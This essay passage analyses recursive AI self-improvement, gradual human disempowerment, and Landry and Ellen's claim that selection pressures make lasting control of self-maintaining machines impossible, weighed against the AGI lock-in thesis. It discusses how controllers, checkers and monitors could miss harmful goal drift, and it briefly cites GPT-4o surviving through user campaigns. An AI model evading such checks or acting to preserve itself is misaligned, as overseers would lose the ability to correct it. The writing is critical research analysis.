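AI companies have quickly automated a large part of their research work. Chan and colleagues collect the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that the company has acknowledged it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement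 safely.

These figures describe how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. A note from the evaluation group METR (2026) lists several reasons why the amount of code overstates the gain. AI may write longer code for the same job, or code that wasn't worth writing before. According to the note, Anthropic put the overall speed-up of its research at well under twofold.

Experts who accept the same productivity figures still disagree about how much overall progress will speed up, because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. The METR note's guess is about 3.5 times. *When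 AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a broader split between observers who see the start of full automation and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop as a whole. They calculate that it becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, about 60% of what is needed, and find that it has been rising. The 15% threshold may be too low, though, because they assumed that software progress and research effort grow equally fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing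 faster than software progress, each unit of effort achieves less, and the loop needs a larger gain to sustain itself.

A self-sustaining loop might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could get rapidly better at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at the rest of the economy's work. The loop could also produce only short spurts of progress. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double in speed, however good the researcher. So even a precise value of r wouldn't be enough to forecast how society will change.

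### Gradual disempowerment

Slower loops could change society even if AI research never accelerates. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden leap in AI or any AI system that sets out to take power.

Their argument starts from the fact that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers; governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials; and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This dependence gives people leverage, because workers can strike, taxpayers can demand a vote, and audiences can walk away. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and produces most of what people read and watch, these threats lose their force. Each institution could then drift from people's interests simply because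 competition rewards the companies and governments that rely on people least.

Each drift can strengthen the others. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to favour them, and favourable rules speed up automation, which makes the government more dependent on that revenue. Companies can pay for media that make such rules popular. People who turn to the state to correct the economy may then find that the state depends on that economy. Kolt and colleagues give a physical example of such coupling, in which a power cut takes down the internet and the loss of the internet causes more power cuts.

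Links between the three institutions can make their drift grow even if each would recover on its own. Suppose that each institution, left alone, would keep 80% of its drift from one decade to the next because people correct the rest. Suppose it also takes on a fraction b of the drift in each of the other two. If all three have drifted equally far, their drift is multiplied each decade by a gain of 0.8 + 2b. If b is 0.05, the gain is 0.9 and the drift fades, but if b is 0.12, the gain is 1.04 and the drift grows. In the second case, someone who studied only the economy would wrongly conclude that it corrects itself.

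With the same numbers, all three would recover if the state alone could shut out the influence of the other two, because the state's gain would then be 0.8 and the remaining pair's 0.92, both below 1. Kulveit and colleagues expect prevention to take far more effort, including international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new basic research. Nobody has estimated b for any country, so we can't tell from this calculation whether that much effort is needed.

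*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) directly challenges *Gradual Disempowerment*, objecting that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human power declines. The objection fairly identifies a missing feedback loop. AI depends on chip factories, power grids, courts and trade, and if the decline of human institutions damaged these, it would also slow the AI progress that was causing it. This negative feedback might stop the decline, or it might come too late to restore what people had lost.

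Another reply is that people can have power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and often do well out of government budgets. Norway stayed democratic after oil made it rich and less dependent on taxing its people's work. But it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and many other oil states did not. This suggests that the order of events matters, as in the other path-dependent systems, and that rights secured before automation might survive it.

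AI could also strengthen people's influence. A citizen with a loyal and capable AI adviser could follow legislation that only lobbyists read now. This argument depends on the adviser serving the citizen rather than the company that trained it, and whether it would is a large part of the dispute.

The evidence for the steps is very uneven. AI is certainly taking over tasks, above all in AI research, but so far this hasn't reduced employers' need for people in general. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the laboratories' models were taking over more of the work. The experiments on chatbots and biased algorithms show that AI can shift people's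 judgements, at least for a session, but they don't show that culture as a whole is drifting from what people want. The claim about the state rests mainly on history and reasoning about incentives. The links between the three institutions, and the claim that people could not regain lost influence, remain conjectures.

Some of the steps would show up in ordinary statistics. If governments come to need people less, the share of their revenue from wage taxes should fall. Researchers could compare countries where this share falls quickly with those where it falls slowly, and check whether public policy matches voters' wishes less closely in the first group. If they find no such difference, the step from being needed less to having less influence would be in serious doubt.

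## Do feedback loops make lasting control of advanced AI impossible?

People who lose influence gradually might still regain it if they tried hard enough. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, argues that beyond a certain point they couldn't. Once machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without people, he thinks, feedback between the machines and their surroundings will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, even if the machines start out with the goals people would want. Remmelt Ellen, whom Landry mentors, presents the argument in *The Control Problem*. Will Petillo wrote a shorter summary with Ellen's help, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*

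### Landry's argument

The argument is about machinery that runs its own mines, factories, power stations and data centres. It has five premises:

1. Such machinery keeps changing, because it learns new code and has to replace parts that wear out.
2. Every part affects its surroundings, and some of those effects make the part more likely to be kept, repaired or copied.
3. A controller, however intelligent, can sense, model and correct only some of these effects.
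4. The effects that escape correction therefore influence which parts persist, and the machinery drifts towards whatever maintains and multiplies machinery.
5. Machines need conditions that people can't survive.

Landry and Ellen conclude that the drift eventually kills everyone. They call this process *substrate-needs convergence*, where the substrate is the physical material the machines are made of.

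This outcome could come about without any machine wanting it. Ellen compares the process to the evolution of flight, in which the hair-like filaments of small dinosaurs became feathers although no dinosaur planned to fly. Something similar has already happened on a small scale with AI. GPT-4o's warmth led users to campaign for its return, and OpenAI kept it available for another six months. This could have happened whether or not the model was trying to survive.

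Ellen's definitions are in *Limits to Control* (2025). System A controls system B if "A can influence system B to achieve A's desired subset of state space", meaning A can keep B within the range of conditions A wants. An AI is safe if the surrounding conditions it causes "fall within the environmental range needed for the survival of humans". This is a low standard, since a world in which everyone survives in misery would meet it. The argument's conclusion is that even this standard cannot be met in the long run.

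The papers define "long term" differently. *Limits to Control* defines it as "into perpetuity" in theory and "over hundreds of years" in practice, while *Fundamental Controllability Limits* uses over a thousand years in practice. If the yearly risk of disaster stays at one in a million, disaster is certain given unlimited time, but the chance of it within a thousand years is about 0.1%. If the risk is instead 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the total never exceeds 2%, even over unlimited time. A claim about perpetuity therefore has little bearing on what people should do now. Landry's own estimate is more relevant, because he expects the process to take less than 500 years.

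Ellen also makes two easily confused claims. The first is that nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction will stay below an acceptable limit. The second is that the risk approaches certainty. Limits on what a controller can know support the first claim. To support the second, Landry and Ellen would also have to show that the uncorrected effects push in a harmful direction and that this push is stronger than the correction.

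### When selection builds up

Selection can build up only if a part's effects change how many copies of it are made, not just how long each copy lasts. Suppose a factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of chip, one lasting five years and the other ten. The longer-lasting kind will eventually make up two thirds of the chips in use, and then its share will stop growing. Its share will keep growing only if having more of these chips in use leads the factory to make more of them.

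Living cells carry their own instructions and copy them when they divide. Chips don't, so a factory that builds only from approved designs could break the link between what a chip does and how many copies the factory makes. The link is harder to break for software, because it spreads easily and developers keep or discard it according to what it does. Ellen regards even a single AI as a population of such components, so putting one AI in charge of everything wouldn't by itself end selection.

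Nearly exact copying has two opposite effects. It makes new variants rarer, but it also passes on faithfully any variant that does arise, and Ellen argues that this would speed up selection. A small model shows which effect matters more. Let x be the share of components carrying a change that helps them spread, and suppose x is small. Each month these components multiply by 1 + s relative to the rest, a controller finds and removes a fraction c of them, and new ones appear at a rate u:

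x(t+1) = (1 + s)(1 − c)·x(t) + u.

This is the simple loop with a gain of (1 + s)(1 − c). If s is 10% and the controller finds half of the changed components each month (c = 50%), the gain is 0.55 and the changed components' share settles at about 2.2 times u. Exact copying makes u tiny, which keeps the settled share tiny. The gain falls below 1 once c exceeds 9.1%, so the controller could miss nine in ten of the changed components each month and still stop them from taking over.

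Ellen's best reply is that safeguards select for the changes they can't detect. For those changes, c is zero and the gain is 1.1, so a change that starts in one component in a million would spread to half of all components in about 12 years.

But an operator can also remove changes without detecting them. If the operator restores every component from an archived original every five years, and one component in a million then acquires the change again, the change spreads to only about 0.03% of components before the next restoration. Animal reproduction has a similar effect. Cells in a body mutate and sometimes turn into cancers, but each new animal grows from a single cell, so it inherits almost none of the mutations that built up in its parents' bodies. However, restoring the components also erases everything they have learnt in those five years. If the operator wants to keep some of that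 knowledge, somebody has to check it first.

### Does a controller have to track every effect?

In Petillo's version of the argument, preserving an AI's goals takes more control than any system can have. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* does not cover the proof of this claim, which Ellen agrees is the main point in dispute. When a commenter asked for the proof, Ellen replied that it would help little until readers understood its premises and unfamiliar language.

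Ellen also reports that a reader of one of these discussions thought the claim that evolution would overwhelm control was "more asserted than proven". Ellen replied that control and selection both work through feedback, but a controller can act only on what its sensors, computers and machinery can handle, whereas selection acts on every physical effect. That is a far larger set, and Ellen concludes that no amount of intelligence can close the gap.

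A controller doesn't need to track every effect, so that comparison doesn't settle the matter. A living room contains about 10²⁷ air molecules, yet a thermostat can keep it comfortable by measuring only the temperature. Similarly, under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller only has to match the disturbances that would move the system away from the controller's goal. To keep people alive, a controller would have to keep temperature, air, water, food and poisons within limits. It could often correct a dangerous change without knowing which of a trillion components had caused it.

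Petillo's version supports the claim with a different contrast, between a gas and three bodies orbiting one another. In a gas, the errors in predicting individual molecules cancel out, so the pressure is predictable. With three orbiting bodies, small errors grow exponentially, and Petillo thinks an AI acting on the whole world may face a problem more like this one. Exponential growth of errors limits forecasts, but it needn't prevent control. For example, the James Webb Space Telescope travels on an unstable path shaped by the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, and its operators keep it there with small engine burns every few weeks.

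The telescope's operators know what to measure, though, and the argument is strongest on this point. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight, even though Boeing and its regulator had tightened their checks after two fatal crashes. A defender of the argument uses this case in the discussion of Petillo's summary to show that disasters come from details nobody thought to check. Knowing what a model can safely leave out is a separate problem from making it accurate. Ellen similarly says that temperature and pressure are easy to measure, but that people's survival also depends on innumerable other conditions.

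The history of the ozone layer gives some support to both sides. Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s, but chemists didn't recognise the threat to the ozone layer until 1974. Governments agreed on limits in 1987, early enough to prevent most of the harm. The speed of a harm can therefore matter more than the number of effects a controller fails to track. Suppose a harm doubles every 20 years and a regulator makes a proportional correction once a year. Under Claussen's condition, the regulator could in principle control the harm using figures up to 28 years old. If the harm doubled every year, even one-year-old figures would be too old. Both results assume that the harm appears in the figures.

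Petillo later expressed the dispute as a formula:

impact on the world = xᵃ − xᵇ.

Here x is the AI's capability, a is how fast the power of its control system grows with capability, and b is how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If b is larger than a, the impact is negative whenever x is above 1. But this threshold depends on the formula's assumption that the two terms are equal when x is 1. If the first term is multiplied by ten and b exceeds a by 0.1, control keeps up until x reaches ten billion. Nobody has measured a or b, so the formula doesn't help resolve the disagreement about whether control can keep up.

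### Do machines need a world that would kill people?

Petillo's summary treats the incompatibility of machines and living things as uncontroversial because chip manufacture involves deadly temperatures and chemicals. But chip factories in populated areas already keep these hazards inside their buildings. Ellen adds that hardware works over a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can survive. This shows that machines could tolerate a world without people, but not that they need one, since a computer that can work at 60 degrees gains nothing from the planet being that hot.

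Growth is a more convincing danger than any special needs the machines might have. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines raised energy use by 3% a year with nuclear power, their waste heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in a little over 200 years. That would warm the planet by about six degrees, not counting further warming from melting ice and extra water vapour. This would happen if the machines simply kept growing and had no reason to stop. The warming would be very easy to measure, so preventing it would depend on whether anything limited the growth.

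Critics have suggested that an AI that cared about people could move its industry into space. Ellen compares this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to leave for another island. Some of the machinery might go, but whatever stayed behind would have the Earth's resources to itself. The comparison works if nothing coordinates the machines. It works less well if an AI can still remove components that disobey it, because nothing controls the members of an invasive species in that way.

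The argument may also wrongly imply that human institutions can't be controlled. People can't track every effect of what they do either, as a commenter objected in the same discussion. Companies, armies and ministries constantly replace their staff and rules, and the ones that attract money and power tend to last. Governments have still limited what factories put into rivers, so being unable to track every effect doesn't make control impossible.

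Petillo answers that people depend on the living world, so a society that ruins its environment harms itself and comes under pressure to stop. Self-sufficient machines would face no such pressure. This difference in incentives is real, but limits on sensing and prediction apply to governments and machines alike, so they can't explain why only the machines must fail. The argument therefore depends on showing that the missing incentive can't be replaced by design.

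One way to replace it would be for an AI to leave some essential work to people and so stay dependent on them. Petillo replies that somebody else would then build an AI without this restriction. Perhaps so, but that problem would come from competition between developers, not from any limit on control, and an agreement or a dominant developer might solve it.

### Theorems about all possible programs

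The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion, but he argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable because of impossibility theorems from fields such as computer science, economics and political theory. Ellen quotes him as writing in 2021 that "no mathematical proof or even rigorous argumentation" had shown the control problem to be solvable. Yampolskiy thinks researchers should establish that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it. This is a fair demand of anyone who promises a guarantee, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible.

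The theorem closest to the question is Rice's theorem, which Landry also appeals to. Under this theorem, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print "fire". Someone could then take any program, block its output, and add a last line that prints "fire". The new program would print "fire" exactly when the original finishes running, so the checker could determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

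The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer in every case, but not one that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell". An operator could refuse to run anything such a checker can't clear. Many individual programs are easy to judge. A program that only counts to ten will finish, and one that controls a two-kilowatt heater can't make it deliver three kilowatts, whatever it computes.

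In the discussion with Petillo's critics, Landry argues that AI is the general case because nobody can predict what a learning system will become. He also says that a program can't predict such properties even approximately, or over the periods that matter. Rice's theorem doesn't establish this. Anyone can find out whether a program prints "fire" within its first million steps on a given input by running it for that many steps. In practice, though, nobody knows which inputs the real world will supply, and the answer may come too late to be useful. A developer can also restrict learning by installing only changes that a checker has cleared, but the system would then reject many harmless improvements, which could put it at a disadvantage against less cautious rivals.

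Other theorems in Yampolskiy's collection also rule out things that safety doesn't require. Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. An AI therefore can't satisfy everyone's preferences in an ideal way. But keeping people alive doesn't require ranking every possible future, and it is something most people want.

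### The opposite forecast

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make some features of society far more stable than they have ever been. *Lock-in* means that a feature of society persists for a very long time despite pressure to change. In the past, rulers died, successors reinterpreted their wishes, and officials pursued their own interests. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally, correct copying errors and keep copies in many places. Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue those goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

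Arithmetic helps explain this confidence about storage. Suppose each copy of a file independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year, and once a year the operator restores all the copies to match the majority.

| Copies | Yearly chance that most are corrupted | Chance of this within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically certain |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% |
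| 21 | 1 in 31 quadrillion | about 1 in 31 billion |

Adding 18 copies turns near-certain failure into near-certain success only if the copies fail independently. If a war or a shared software fault has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of corrupting all of them, failure within a million years is practically certain, however many copies there are. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could still end the stability.

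The thesis depends on several other assumptions. Developers must be able to build AI systems that reliably pursue a chosen goal. The institution must be powerful enough that no rival can overthrow it, which would probably require most of the world's powers to support or submit to it. Somebody must want this much stability. The thesis is mainly about what would be possible, so it doesn't imply that lock-in is likely.

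Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but later called it a weak point of that argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes his main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it. Other critics argue that to keep its values stable, an institution might have to prevent any reasoning that could change them, including much of philosophy. But new technologies raise philosophical questions, such as how to use them safely, so banning this kind of reasoning could slow technical progress or make it more dangerous.

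Lock-in would also not be lasting human control. In Chin and colleagues' sense, people are in control only if they can change their goals as well as achieve them. An AI institution that followed its founders' instructions for ten thousand years would meet Ellen's standard of safety as long as people survived, but perhaps nobody alive during that time could change the instructions.

### Can anyone check what a learning system has become?

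Landry and Ellen expect AI's goals to drift whatever anyone does, while Finnveden and colleagues think the goals could be kept the same almost indefinitely. They disagree about whether anyone can tell if a system that has learnt something new still pursues its old goals, not about whether data can be copied accurately. In the exchange about Petillo's summary, Ellen accepts that engineers can correct errors in stored bits with high confidence, and that backups work well in aircraft, where the software isn't constantly changing.

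Errors in a copied file are easy to detect because a correct copy is identical to the original. A system that has learnt is supposed to differ from its original version, so comparing the two no longer shows whether anything is wrong. Ellen argues in *The Control Problem* that it becomes less clear what counts as an error at each higher level, from bits to circuits to the behaviour of a whole network. Checking also takes time, and the checker must itself change to interpret what the system has learnt.

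A critic there suggested that an aligned AI could design a successor with error correction so good that practically no copy would be corrupted before the end of the universe. Ellen answered that this attributes "a magical quality to error correction code". The reply is fair if the successor keeps learning, because such codes protect whatever is stored, including a mistaken lesson. Another critic proposed a hundred layers of defence, each of which would report faults in the others. That would help against independent faults, but layers that had all learnt from the same misleading data might all approve the same harmful change.

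Finnveden has said that the case for stability would be straightforward if an AI's goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, since the operator could then store the goals in a protected file and let everything else learn. Current language models have no such file, because training stores goals and knowledge in the same parameters. An institution could still keep archived versions of its AI and have them judge each new one. It could also stop its AI from learning beyond a certain point, but the institution might then be unable to deal with a new disease or a cleverer rival.

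The longer control must last, the smaller the share of harmful changes the checker can miss. Suppose a system makes 1,000 updates a year, one in 1,000 would change its goals for the worse, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those. A harmful change then gets through about once in a thousand years. To reduce that to once in a million years, the checker would have to miss only one in a million. If new versions become harder to understand as they improve, the miss rate will rise, as Ellen expects. But if they also become better at checking one another, the rate could fall fast enough for Finnveden and colleagues to be right.

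Researchers could begin to measure whether checking keeps up by training a series of AI systems, having each one check its successor, and secretly planting harmful changes along the way. They would record the share of planted changes that each checker missed. A steady fall in that share over many generations would count against Landry's claim that control must fail, although it couldn't show that the checkers would also find kinds of change that the researchers hadn't thought to plant.
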